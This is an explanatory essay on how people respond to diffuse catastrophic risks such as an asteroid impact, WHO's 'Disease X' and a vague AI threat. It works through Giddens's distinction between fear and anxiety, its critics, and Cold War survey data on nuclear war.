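# How people respond to catastrophic risks that have no specific, identifiable threat

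## What makes a catastrophic risk diffuse?

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or ruin the lives of very large numbers of people. Experts can name the cause of some of these dangers, how it would do harm and even the day it would happen, but for others they can say little more than that something terrible might happen. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens distinguished fear, which has a definite object, from anxiety, which has none. One claim based on this distinction is that people facing an unspecified catastrophe carry on with their routines or take general precautions, such as storing food, while people facing a specific threat act against it.

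Some dangers can be described in much more detail than others. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of asteroid observers and modellers, issued a notice about an asteroid that a telescope in Chile had first reported a month earlier. The notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of an impact on that date at 1.3%. The astronomers thought the asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across and expected an impact to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. They had also identified where it might hit, a strip running from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia.

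*Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), lists diseases for which WHO wants research under way before an emergency begins. Eight entries name a disease or a group of related ones, such as Ebola, Lassa fever or Zika. The ninth, "Disease X", stands for a pathogen that is not yet known to cause disease in humans and that could set off a serious international epidemic. WHO added it in February 2018, according to *Disease X*, an explainer from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI).

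The general claim that artificial intelligence could somehow destroy humanity doesn't specify which system would do this, by what steps or when, although some people who make it have a detailed story in mind. It may still come with a probability estimate. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* noted that executives and AI safety researchers have offered figures for "P(doom)", the probability that AI will bring about a large-scale catastrophe.

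### What can be missing from a threat

In 1990, the disaster researchers Mileti and Sorensen wrote that an emergency warning should cover the hazard and its consequences, the protective action to take, the location and population at risk, the time by which to act, and the name of the issuer. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023), which developed ready-made wording for alerts to American mobile phones, starts from their list.

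A warning about a flood or tornado can cover the hazard and its consequences in one item, because everyone knows roughly how these hazards kill. For a catastrophe that nobody has lived through, it helps to list the two separately. The sender's name can be left out because it describes the warning, not the danger. That leaves five things that may be missing from a threat: the cause, the path from cause to harm, the place, the date, and a countermeasure that people know to work.

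| | Asteroid 2024 YR4, as of January 2025 | Disease X | General claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One asteroid, 40–90 metres across | A microbe of unknown identity | Some future system or systems |
| Path to harm | Impact and blast | Infection, by an unknown route | Left open |
| Place | A strip from the eastern Pacific to South Asia | Could start anywhere and spread | Everywhere |
| Date | 22 December 2032 | Unknown | Unknown |
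| Countermeasure | Deflection, which NASA has tried on another asteroid | Broad measures now, a specific vaccine only later | Hard to test while the path is open |

A threat is diffuse when nobody can name a definite cause, path, place or time for it. The lack of a countermeasure does not make a threat diffuse, since a perfectly specific danger may also have no remedy. It is on the list because it limits what people can do. When someone does not act on a vague threat, an observer cannot tell from the behavior alone whether the person is held back by the vagueness or by the lack of a remedy.

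There is at least an outline of a way to deflect asteroids. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 metres wide that orbits the larger Didymos. The collision shortened Dimorphos's twelve-hour orbit by 33 minutes. *NASA's DART mission changed orbit of asteroid Didymos around sun* (O'Neill, 2026) reported that it also took 0.15 seconds off the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun. Over the years, a change that small can be enough to make an asteroid miss Earth. But the technique depends on finding the asteroid early enough, and other asteroids may not respond as Dimorphos did. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has since arrived at Dimorphos, and *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that researchers would spend six months working out how the collision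 affected the asteroid.

Many dangers are specific in some respects and unknown in others. The cause and course of a nuclear war are well understood, but nobody knows when one might happen. Scientists can also narrow an unknown without resolving it. For WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries reviewed the evidence on 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria. They could not say which pathogen would cause the next pandemic, but laboratories are better off knowing which families to worry about than knowing only that a pandemic is coming.

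A catastrophic risk can leave people with no location to avoid either because they don't know where it would strike or because it would strike everywhere. In the second case, as with a danger to all of humanity, the location is known, but there is nowhere to move to.

How diffuse a risk is depends on what people know about it, so it can change while the danger itself stays the same. On 26 December 2024, the asteroid 2024 YR4 was already on its course and a telescope had photographed it, but nobody had reported it yet. For everyone on Earth, it was still part of the general possibility that an asteroid might hit somewhere, some day. Five weeks later, it had a name, a possible impact date and a map of where it might hit. Similarly, the virus that causes COVID-19 fitted the description of Disease X until doctors in Wuhan began to see patients, and COVID-19 now has its own entry on WHO's list.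 Diffuseness can also differ from one person to the next. In January 2025, an astronomer knew a great deal about 2024 YR4, while someone living in the strip where it might hit who had read the news knew the possible date but not whether the blast would reach their town.

### Improbable, distant and statistical risks

It is easy to confuse a diffuse danger with an unlikely one. The odds on 2024 YR4 show why they are separate. The chance of impact climbed from 1.3% to a peak of 3.1% in mid-February 2025 and then collapsed to 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). Through all of this the date under discussion never moved from 22 December 2032. (A 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon on that day lingered for another year, until astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 to rule it out, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not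 impact the Moon* (2026) announced.)

Warning agencies also separate how likely a danger is from the details of what might happen. FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, advises alert writers to give the likelihood of an impact as well as the hazard, location and timeframe. Agencies differ widely in how likely a danger must be before they tell anyone. IAWN sends a notice when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. Under the original guidelines for American phone alerts, which *The Warning Lexicon* summarises, alerts are for events that have happened, are happening or have at least a 50% chance of happening. An alert writer and an asteroid tracker can therefore be equally exact about what might happen, even when the probabilities are very different.

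A danger can be far in the future without being diffuse. NASA calculates that Bennu, another near-Earth asteroid, has a 1 in 2,700 chance of striking the Earth on 24 September 2182. That figure was hard to calculate because Bennu will pass close to the Earth in 2135, and the Earth's gravity will bend its path. NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Sheds Light on Hazardous Asteroid Bennu* explains that there is an extremely small chance Bennu will then fly through a gravitational keyhole, a region of space that would set it on course for a later collision. Hardly any adult reading this will be alive in 2182, but the possible impact has a specific date, unlike Disease X, which could appear as soon as next month.

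Statistical risks are a third case that people confuse with diffuse ones. A risk is statistical when experts know its rate across a population but cannot predict who the victims will be. Road deaths are the standard example. Nobody knows which drivers will die next year or exactly when, but the cause and the path are clear (a vehicle hits something or someone at speed), and traffic engineers can identify the junctions where it happens most. The uncertainty may make the danger feel vague to a driver, but people who want to reduce it have measures that help, such as seat belts and lower speed limits.

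A researcher who puts P(doom) from AI at 20% has so far given a probability but none of the other details on the list. For the asteroid Bennu, we have all of those details, but the probability of impact is very low. A theory of how people respond to diffuse threats has to predict different behaviour in the two cases for reasons other than the difference in probability.

### Four kinds of response

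People can do several things about a danger. Suppose, for example, a parent hears that the walk to school "isn't safe".

- **Carrying on as before.** The parent walks the child to school the usual way.
- **General precaution.** The parent puts a first-aid kit and a card with emergency phone numbers in the child's bag, which would help with a fall, a car or a lost child alike.
- **Targeted precaution.** The parent learns that lorries cut the corner at one junction and takes a longer route that avoids it.
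- **Collective action to remove the source.** Parents get together and press the council to ban lorries from the street.

These responses can overlap, and one person may do all but the first. Carrying on is also the hardest to interpret, because a researcher can't tell from the parent's walk alone what is behind it. The parent might not believe the warning, might have weighed it and decided the walk is fine, might feel helpless, or might find that the ordinary morning keeps the worry out of mind, the possibility that interests Giddens.

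The same distinctions hold for institutions. Research on a Lassa fever vaccine is a targeted precaution. WHO's plan for Disease X is a general one, since it calls for "cross-cutting" research that would also be useful against an unknown pathogen. Research on whole families of viruses falls somewhere between. CIDRAP's *Global leaders stress importance of broad-based, cooperative research* reported that WHO and CEPI called for more of it in 2024, alongside research on individual microbes. A telescope survey of the sky is a general precaution because the astronomers do not know what they will find, but its purpose is to turn a diffuse threat into a specific one so that somebody can take a targeted precaution later.

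Each response also needs different information. To take a targeted precaution, people must know something about the cause or the path, and often the place and time as well. Collective action to remove the source can do without most of this, as long as people know what the source is. Campaigners can demand that governments scrap their nuclear weapons without any view on how a war would start. For Disease X, there is not yet a known pathogen to campaign against. In the general claim about AI, the source of the risk is identifiable in a loose sense, since people know who builds advanced systems even if they cannot say which system would do the harm.

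### Three claims in one

The idea that diffuse threats produce routine and general precautions combines a description of how people respond, an explanation of why, and an evaluation of whether they are right to. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, people might carry on with their lives under a vague threat, which fits the description, but do so because they think nothing they could do would matter, which doesn't fit the explanation. If they are right to carry on, the evaluation holds even though the explanation fails.

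On this description, people facing a diffuse threat mostly keep to their routines or take general precautions, while people facing a specific threat take targeted action. Part of this is true by definition, because nobody can take a targeted precaution against a threat that offers no target. Evidence is needed to show whether people choose routine and stockpiles over collective action when the danger is vague, and whether they act once it becomes specific.

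The best support for the description would be a record of what comparable people did when the same danger took a vaguer or more specific form. Large protest movements against a danger with no date or path would count against it, and so would crowds who ignored exact warnings. A report that most people carried on as usual under a vague threat would show very little on its own, because most people may do so under any threat. What people did is also better evidence than what they say they would do. *The Warning Lexicon* points out that researchers on warnings have mostly measured perceptions. It adds that asking about intended behaviour has its own problems, because an imagined emergency lacks the cues people would get from their surroundings and neighbours, and because people tend to overestimate how readily they would protect themselves.

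It is hard to establish that people respond in this way because the threat has no object, since vague threats tend to differ from specific ones in other respects too. They may seem less likely or further off, and often nobody offers a remedy. The problem is worse with warnings, because a complete warning on Mileti and Sorensen's list includes instructions. If people act on a complete warning and ignore a vague one, the instructions could alone explain the difference.

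A fair test of whether a threat's vagueness explains how people respond would vary only how precisely they can picture the danger, holding its probability, its severity and the available remedy fixed. The explanation would gain support if behaviour changed and people given the vague version also reported apprehension without a definite object. It would lose support if people facing an equally vague threat acted as soon as someone gave them something useful to do. It would also lose support if people facing a specific but hopeless threat kept to the same routines as those facing a vague one, because the lack of a remedy would then explain the behaviour at least as well as the lack of a definite object.

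**The evaluation** is the claim that people are right, or wrong, to respond as they do. A survey of behaviour can't settle this alone, because the claim also needs a standard for judging that behaviour. Under a sensible standard, the judgement depends on what people could have known at the time, what options they had, and whether those options would have reduced the expected harm enough to be worth taking. Evidence that cheap general measures work against many different dangers would support general precautions, as would evidence that money spent preparing for one guessed path to catastrophe is usually wasted. Evidence that people could have afforded to identify the specific danger or remove its source, but stockpiled food instead, would count against general precautions.

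Whether a catastrophe happened is poor evidence of whether someone responded sensibly to the risk. In January 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 had an estimated 1.3% chance of hitting Earth. An office worker in South Asia who did nothing about it behaved sensibly, because there was nothing useful for them to do yet, and that would have been true even if the odds had kept rising that spring. An astronomer with a large telescope had a good reason to keep observing the asteroid at the same odds.

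## How does Giddens distinguish fear from anxiety?

Someone who hears that a catastrophe is possible and then goes to work as usual may have barely thought about it, as Giddens (1991) suggested in *Modernity and Self-Identity*, or may have thought it over and found nothing useful to do. The book is about how people keep a sense of who they are when tradition no longer defines it for them. Its second chapter distinguishes fear from anxiety. The chapter discusses infancy first, because Giddens thought that anxiety threatens something people build in their first years of life.

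### From an infant's trust to an adult's routine

Giddens argued that to cope when its caregivers leave, a baby has to develop a faith that they will come back. He called this faith basic trust, a term he took from the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson. He also took up the idea of another psychoanalyst, Donald Winnicott, that an infant is always on the brink of an unthinkable anxiety. Routine helps to hold off that anxiety from the first days of life. When the same person keeps returning, and feeding and sleep follow a familiar order, the child learns to rely on people and things and to see itself as distinct from them.

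An adult who has come through this well has ontological security, a settled sense that self and world are continuous and reliable. Giddens also defined it as possessing "'answers' to fundamental existential questions" (quoted in Kinnvall and Mitzen, 2020, *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*), including whether the outside world is real and what to make of one's own death. Few people could defend their answers, but Giddens thought that everybody answers these questions in practice. A woman who catches the 7.40 train every weekday acts as if the station will be there, her colleagues are real and today will lead on to tomorrow. Giddens called this unspoken know-how practical consciousness. It isn't unconscious in Freud's sense, because nothing stops her from putting it into words if someone asks.

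Giddens cited experiments by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel as evidence of how much people depend on such routines. The experiments broke the unspoken conventions of ordinary conversation, and the other participants immediately became disoriented and reacted dramatically. Giddens concluded that everyday conventions had been keeping anxiety under control. That is a lot to infer from the experiments, because people might react strongly out of embarrassment, or because they think someone is making fun of them, without feeling any dread about the nature of reality.

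Basic trust also gives people what Giddens called a protective cocoon, which keeps most possible dangers out of consideration. Anyone who seriously considered everything that could go wrong in a day, including the dangers reported in the news, would struggle to get through it. Carrigan (2014), in *No of course the roof won't cave in*, gives the example of a helicopter crashing into the venue during a concert. This could happen, but a person who dwelt on it would find every concert ruined. Giddens described the cocoon, in a passage Carrigan quotes, as "essentially a sense of 'unreality' rather than a firm conviction of security". The concertgoer would agree that helicopters crash but doesn't treat a crash as something that could happen that night.

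Events can break the cocoon, usually for a short time. Giddens gives the example of a driver who passes a serious accident, slows down for a few miles and then speeds up again. The driver already knew that people die on the roads, so he learned very little from the crash, but it made the risk feel real until the feeling wore off.

According to ReviseSociology's *Giddens – Fate, Risk and Security* (2016), Giddens added in a later chapter that people tend to judge the risks of a whole way of life together and do much of this without conscious thought. The woman on the 7.40 train accepted the risk of a crash when she took a job in the city, perhaps without thinking about it, and she does not reassess it each morning.

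Routine differs from blind habit. Giddens thought that sticking to routines whatever happens is a neurotic compulsion that comes from a failure of basic trust. Someone with enough trust can improvise and take up new experiences, because a change of plan doesn't threaten their whole sense of the world.

### Fear has an object and anxiety does not

Giddens defines fear as a response to a specific threat, so it has a definite object. Anxiety is a general emotional state, and understanding it requires looking at the whole security system a person has built up since infancy, not only their current situation. Giddens said that practically everyone who had studied the subject separated the two. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, however, used "fear" for something close to Giddens's anxiety. *The perils of 'uncertainty' for fear of crime research* quotes him as writing that "'Fear' is the name we give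 to our uncertainty".

Giddens also thought that fear and anxiety affect behaviour differently. He distinguished anxiety from anxious readiness, in which a person's body and attention prepare for a source of danger, which helps them respond appropriately. Anxiety itself, he wrote, is passive and tends to paralyse relevant action. This is the closest he comes in the chapter to saying that people do nothing useful about a danger they can't specify. He supported this claim with psychoanalytic theory and did not compare how frightened and anxious people behave.

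Since anxiety has no object of its own, it can attach itself to substitutes. Many of Freud's patients had an obsession or fixation but otherwise seemed fairly free of anxiety. Giddens argued that the rigid behaviour had absorbed it. If the person can't carry out the behaviour, the anxiety returns in a wave. The substitute is indirectly connected to whatever first caused the anxiety, but the person does not consciously recognise the connection.

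In the same passage, Giddens described anxiety as fear that has lost its object. The dangers behind it are internal and stem from the infant's fear of separation from its caregiver. Here he relied on the American psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, who thought that infants feel a parent's disapproval as anxiety long before they can understand it. Because this happens while the self is still forming, Giddens argued, people find it very hard to step back from the feeling and say what it is about. He added that people who say "I feel anxious" usually do know what they are anxious about, and that anxiety without an object is mostly unconscious.

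A diffuse threat is therefore different from anxiety in Giddens's sense. Disease X, the unknown pathogen on WHO's list, is an external danger, and an epidemiologist can plan for it calmly. People can also feel anxious about definite things, and Kinnvall and Mitzen mention tests and doctor's appointments among their everyday examples. Giddens's chapter supports the claim that people meet unspecified catastrophes with routine only if we assume that a diffuse external danger stirs up a much older inner insecurity. That may be true, but the passage on fear and anxiety does not establish it. Giddens wrote about nuclear war and similar dangers separately, listing four ways of living with them, from pragmatic acceptance to radical engagement.

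### Kierkegaard, Freud, Tillich and Laing

Giddens built his account from older ideas, most of which he changed. He took the link between anxiety and freedom from the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who called anxiety "freedom's actuality as the possibility of possibility" (in the translation that the German sociologist Heinz Bude uses). In Giddens's more ordinary version, people can imagine different futures that depend on what they do now, and this ability brings anxiety. Of the ideas Giddens drew on, Kierkegaard's applies best to an unspecified catastrophe, because a person needs only to imagine that something could happen to feel anxious.

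Giddens's distinction between fear and anxiety draws on Freud. In the English version of Freud's lecture *Fear and Anxiety*, reposted by HackerNoon, anxiety (*Angst*) is "a condition regardless of any objective", while fear (*Furcht*) is "essentially directed toward an object". (The translator also uses "fear" for *Angst* in other sentences.) Freud thought that readiness for danger was useful if it stayed brief and turned into flight or defence, but that the feeling got in the way if it developed fully. Giddens kept this point almost unchanged. According to the psychoanalytic encyclopedia No Subject, Freud came to see anxiety as a signal that either an external or an internal danger can set off. Giddens placed more stress on internal danger.

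The theologian Paul Tillich wrote of "the courage to be", the courage to affirm life while knowing that it will end. Giddens traced this courage to the trust a child learns from its carers.

The idea of ontological security comes from the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing, who wrote about severely distressed people who had lost it. Cash (2022), in *Anxiety, ambivalence and sublimation*, recalls his harrowing accounts. Giddens extended the concept to everyone, including the majority who seldom notice that they have this security.

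Giddens did not separate normal anxiety from neurotic anxiety, a distinction that would have been useful for thinking about catastrophes. The American psychologist Rollo May, whose work Bay Path University's *Chapter 25* describes, did separate them, and held that anxiety could be a response to a threat as real as death from tuberculosis. Giddens thought the division unnecessary because, in his view, all anxiety depends on unconscious processes and so is both normal and neurotic. He thought anxiety varies in its strength and in what a person has repressed. This makes it harder to say whether someone's anxiety about a pandemic, for example, is in proportion to the danger.

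### A gas leak and a vague warning

Giddens wrote that people handle dangers, and the fears that go with them, through emotional and behavioural "formulas" that have become part of everyday life. Suppose a woman comes home and smells gas in the kitchen. She is afraid of a present danger with a specific cause and place, and she knows the formula for it: leave the light switches alone, open a window, get out and phone the emergency line. Once the engineer has fixed the leak, she may sniff around the cooker for a few days, as a driver slows down for a while after passing a crash, and then she will stop.

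Now suppose there was no gas, and a friend whose judgement she respects told her that evening that something terrible may happen, but couldn't say what, where or when. She has no formula for this. On Giddens's account, she may feel uneasy for a while and then make dinner. She can do this without thinking her friend is wrong, because the possibility stays unreal to her, and the routine of making dinner helps keep it unreal. If the unease does break through, it may attach to something else. She might be unable to sleep without checking the cooker several times, although nobody has mentioned gas.

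The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gas leak has a remedy as well as an object. Giddens's own material suggests that both matter, since he cites Freud's remark that how anxious a person feels depends largely on their knowledge of the outside world and their sense of power over it. If the woman smelled gas while stuck in a lift, the threat would be just as specific, but she could do very little about it. She would feel fear by Giddens's definition, and probably anxiety too by Freud's remark, but we can't infer from either what she would do.

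With that caveat, several predictions follow from the account:

- Most of the time, most people will not think about an unspecified catastrophe, and yet if somebody asks them they won't claim to be safe from it.
- When an event makes a danger vivid, people will change their behaviour briefly and then go back to what they were doing.
- People who face a specific threat will fall back on whatever response to it they have already learned.
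- If something breaks up people's routines, they will become anxious even when the danger has not grown, and they will try to restore the routines.
- People who never developed much basic trust will either be unable to shut dangers out or cling to their routines rigidly.

Giddens explains why people carry on as before and put danger out of mind, and he also discusses targeted responses to specific threats. He does not explain general precautions, such as storing supplies or fitting better locks, even though half of the claim that his distinction between fear and anxiety is supposed to support concerns them.

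Giddens's idea of substitutes might describe some people under a vague threat, such as a householder whose repeated checking of the locks absorbs the anxiety, but it doesn't explain general precautions. A substitute in his sense is a rigid pattern that a person chooses because of an unconscious connection with the original source of the anxiety, whether or not it would help in an emergency. Somebody who buys two weeks' worth of food, puts it in a cupboard and forgets about it doesn't fit that description. The theory also doesn't explain why so many people choose food and locks in particular, when people with different childhoods ought to end up with very different substitutes.

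### Does the theory leave room for people who change things?

Kinnvall and Mitzen report a criticism by Ian Craib, a British sociologist who wrote about psychoanalysis. Craib thought that Giddens had oversimplified the psychoanalytic ideas he borrowed to make them fit structuration theory, the theory Giddens was already known for. It holds that people's everyday actions maintain social structures, which in turn shape what people do. Psychoanalysts usually describe people as divided, with wishes that conflict with each other and with the rules they live by, but the people in Giddens's theory mostly follow the rules and find comfort in them.

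Giddens's own chapter partly answers this criticism. He wrote that daily routines are full of tension and express deep ambivalence, since a child first meets routine as discipline. He also thought trust was creative, a leap in the dark that leaves a person open to new experience. Craib still has a point, because Giddens makes little use of this conflict when he explains how people deal with danger. He says that a routine holds anxiety off, but much less about when someone would get fed up with the routine and break it. John Cash, in an article that Kinnvall and Mitzen introduce, argued that Giddens leaves people with a choice between living by the established order and falling into chaos. Cash thought people can also turn to half-forgotten or suppressed ways of living in their culture when the current arrangement fails.

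Critics make a related complaint about the international relations scholars who adopted Giddens's ideas in the 2000s and applied them to states. They say this work has a status quo bias because it explains well why people and governments stay attached to existing arrangements, but poorly why anyone tries to change them. Rossdale (2015), in *Enclosing critique*, supported this criticism with examples from anti-militarist movements, whose members refuse the search for a secure and stable self. He thought that sorting everyone into the ontologically secure and insecure leaves such people out. The objection is serious for catastrophic risk, because a theory of routine has trouble explaining people who campaign against a danger with no date.

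Kinnvall and Mitzen, who both helped build this field, accepted that much of its work, including some of their own, leaned towards conservatism and conflict. They blamed this partly on Giddens and partly on researchers' choice of subjects, which were mostly wars and rivalries. They proposed going back to anxiety. They wrote that fear leads to fight or flight, while anxiety can lead to many things, including paralysis, compulsive repetition and entrepreneurship, and can show up as excitement as well as dread. They call this multifinality, meaning that one cause can have many effects. The economist John Maynard Keynes had a similar idea when he wrote about "animal spirits", the energy that leads some people to invest and experiment even though they can't know the outcome.

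The political scientist Bahar Rumelili argued, in work on societies coming out of conflict, that anxiety has a positive potential. When a long conflict ends, people lose an enemy that had defined who they were, which is unsettling but also gives them a chance to form an identity that doesn't depend on having an enemy. In *Integrating anxiety into international relations theory*, Rumelili (2020) turned to Thomas Hobbes, whom scholars of international relations usually read as saying that people without a common power over them live in fear of one another. Rumelili read him as describing anxiety too, and argued that it belongs among the basic conditions of world politics. However, Felix Berenskoetter, whose article appeared alongside hers, doubted that a focus on anxiety was enough by itself to explain radical action.

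These replies answer the objection that the theory can only describe conformists. Giddens could have answered it more simply by pointing out that radical engagement is one of his own four ways of living with very large dangers. The replies also weaken the claim about diffuse threats. If anxiety can drive people to protest or invent as readily as it can freeze them, a diffuse threat need not lead to routine.

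### How leaders turn anxiety into fear

Kinnvall and Mitzen quote Tillich's line that "anxiety strives to become fear because fear can be met with courage." A person can run away from an enemy, fight one or vote to keep one out, but can't do any of this with a mood. Politicians can take advantage of that through what Kinnvall and Mitzen call the politics of fear. When a public is already uneasy, perhaps because of a pandemic, a financial crisis or the decline of secure jobs, a leader tells people that the danger is a particular group, at home or abroad, and that there is no time to lose. The unease now has an object, and the leader can promise to get rid of it by building walls, expanding the police or expelling people.

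Kinnvall and Mitzen think the relief does not last, because the policies address physical safety and leave the original anxiety untouched. A wall, for example, doesn't resolve people's doubts about who they are or whether their way of life will continue. They add that living in a permanent state of emergency may leave people less secure than before, which would give the next leader more insecurity to appeal to.

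As evidence, they point to the spread of authoritarian rule. They cite Hungary, Poland and Serbia, and a count by the American organisation Freedom House of thirteen straight years of decline in global freedom. They call these trends suggestive, which is a fair description, because democracy could decline for many reasons and the figures don't show that anxious voters were the ones who supported strongmen. Psychologists have since tested part of the idea in experiments on whether people under a vague threat look for an enemy.

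A specific threat leads to useful precautions only if people have identified the right threat. People do act once their fear has a definite object, but politics can direct that fear at something unrelated to the danger. A government that responded to a pandemic by blaming foreigners could produce plenty of targeted action and save nobody from the disease.

Fear is less automatic than the contrast with anxiety suggests. The spiked article *The only thing we have to fear is the 'culture of fear' itself* draws on the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's idea of "feeling rules", a culture's unspoken expectations about what people ought to feel. On this view, people partly learn from those around them what to fear and how much. A leader who names an enemy therefore depends on an audience that has already learned to fear that enemy.

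### Can anyone test it?

A theory that allows for paralysis, repetition and new action will fit almost anything people do. In *The concept of anxiety in ontological security studies*, Krickel-Choi (2022) observed that some scholars in the field treat anxiety as an obstacle to action and others as a call to action, and that studies using the same theory reach contradictory conclusions for reasons that aren't obvious. Gellwitzki raised a more basic problem in *The positions of ontological insecurity in international relations*, which is how a researcher would find out whether a person, a group or a state is ontologically secure.

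Asking people how they feel about an unspecified catastrophe cannot test Giddens's account, because it can explain a report of no unease as the cocoon working and a report of a lot of unease as something breaking through. Both answers fit because Giddens thought that most anxiety stays out of awareness, and Kinnvall and Mitzen agree. They also describe existential anxiety as "a constant and not a variable", part of being human. But something that is the same for everybody cannot explain why one person freezes and another joins a protest. The difference must come from other things, such as money, friends, leaders or past experience, which raises the question of how much anxiety explains.

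This might not have troubled Giddens, who presented the book as a work of analysis and used simplified types to bring out general features of modern life, without going through the exceptions. That is a reasonable way to write social theory, as long as nobody cites the book as evidence of how people behave.

Some of what Giddens wrote can be tested, including his example of the driver who passes an accident. Researchers could record the speeds of cars on a stretch of road before and after a crash and see how long drivers stay slow. If they were still driving more carefully months later, with no new crash to remind them, Giddens would be wrong about how quickly the cocoon closes. If they sped up again within a day, he would be right about the behaviour but not necessarily about its cause, because the drivers might have decided that one crash is weak evidence that the road is dangerous. So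 the researchers would also need to ask them how likely they thought an accident was. Giddens's account requires that drivers return to their old speed while still admitting that the risk is as high as it looked when they passed the wreck. If their estimate of the risk fell along with their caution, that would explain their behaviour without a cocoon.

Researchers could test Giddens's claim that routines keep anxiety away by comparing people who face the same danger, only some of whom have had their daily lives disrupted. He would expect the disrupted group to be more anxious and to try to restore their old habits. Researchers would need to rule out ordinary reasons for this, since a school closure, for example, can upset parents without causing existential dread. Brain research can help establish whether fear and anxiety are separate processes, but it would not show whether routines prevent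 anxiety.

The broader version allows many outcomes, so it needs a rule for predicting beforehand who will respond in which way. Kinnvall and Mitzen hint at one when they suggest that, if a crisis raises existential questions, people without the practical resources to manage them are quick to look for certainty, often by dividing the world into Us and Them. A researcher could turn that into a prediction by measuring people's resources before a crisis and then seeing who retreats into certainty and who tries something new. If the researcher instead infers people's resources afterwards from how they behaved, no result could disprove the prediction.

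## How did people live with the threat of nuclear war?

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens (1990) described how people live with high-consequence risks, his term for dangers that threaten millions of people, or everyone, and that no individual can control. His main example was nuclear war. By then, at the end of the Cold War, researchers had been asking Americans about nuclear weapons for four decades, so his account can be compared with a long record of their answers.

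### Dangers that nobody can control

Giddens pointed out that nobody chooses to run this kind of risk and that even states cannot fully control it. He took from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck the idea that such dangers leave no "others", meaning that no group is safe from them and no group can be held responsible. The claim about responsibility is odd when applied to nuclear war, since everyone knew which governments had built the weapons.

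Giddens is more convincing about everyday life. Most people can't keep such a danger in mind all day, and those around them discourage them from trying. Someone who worried constantly about nuclear war would seem disturbed, and even raising the subject at a party could seem hysterical or gauche. He illustrates this with a dinner party in Carolyn See's novel *Golden Days*. A guest suggests that the main character's fear of nuclear war is a metaphor for all her other fears. She answers, perhaps shouting, that the other fears are a metaphor for her fear of nuclear war. The guest stares at her, and everyone goes in to eat.

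Giddens thought that people fall back on a sense of fate, a vague feeling that events will take their own course, so that they don't have to worry about the danger or confront it. He believed the drawback is that they repress their anxiety, and that the dread then unconsciously affects how they feel about the future of humanity.

He also called the greatest dangers "counterfactual", because only the catastrophe could demonstrate them. Hiroshima and Chernobyl give some sense of what could happen, but nobody can run a trial of a full nuclear war. Deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to strike back, has the same problem. A war would show that it had failed, but years of peace don't show that it works. Giddens thought their counterfactual nature was the main reason such dangers seem unreal.

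It can't be the whole reason, because people believe many things on partial evidence, and by 1990 they had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in ruins. A danger can also be hypothetical and still specific, like the possible impact of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

After listing radiation leaks, poisoned seas, lost rainforest and exhausted topsoil, Giddens remarked that the reader was probably feeling numb by now, almost bored. He observed that people pay less attention to dangers when they hear about many of them over and over, but he did not measure this effect.

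### Four adaptive reactions

Giddens thought people could adapt to these risks in four ways, and he doubted that the range of experts' reactions differed much from everyone else's.

People who show pragmatic acceptance concentrate on daily tasks rather than on the danger. Giddens took his example from Dorothy Rowe's study of how the possibility of nuclear war affected everyday life. One person told her they lived with it by not thinking about it, because thinking about it was frightening. This didn't always work, and they often had appalling visions of what the weapons would do. Giddens saw such people's numbness as a sign of deep underlying anxiety.

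Sustained optimism is a continued faith in reason, especially in science. One example is the experts who held that deterrence had worked and would keep working indefinitely. Some religious beliefs also fit well with this outlook.

Cynical pessimists feel the anxiety but reduce it with humour or weariness. Giddens mentions *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's comedy about nuclear war. The same outlook can lead people to enjoy the present while they have it. He thought pessimism without cynicism offers no formula for action and in an extreme form leads to paralysing depression.

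In radical engagement, people try to reduce or remove the danger, usually by joining a social movement. They are also optimists, but they put their hope in campaigning.

Some people prepared privately for nuclear war during the Cold War, and the descriptions above don't cover them. A family that dug a fallout shelter hadn't put the war out of mind, didn't trust deterrence to hold, and was neither joking nor campaigning. Giddens's account of anxiety also leaves out private preparation.

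### What Americans believed, felt and did

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies covering 1945 to the mid-1980s, most of them surveys of American adults. She found that people's answers had changed little over that period and hardly varied with age, sex, education or income.

People thought a nuclear war would be terrible but not very likely. In a 1983 Gallup poll, about half of Americans called nuclear war unlikely, and about a quarter called it fairly likely. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in a Chicago sample put it at one in two. The share who rated their chances of surviving one as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in 1983. When interviewers asked people to describe a nuclear war, they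 mostly spoke of destruction in general terms and talked more about buildings than people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering.

When asked how the prospect of nuclear war made them feel, people mentioned fear, terror and sadness. Yet most seldom thought about it and reported little worry. About 77% supported a mutual freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, although most opposed a freeze by the United States alone. Fiske found that "most people do nothing" about the threat. They did not write to their representatives, give money to campaign groups or sign petitions.

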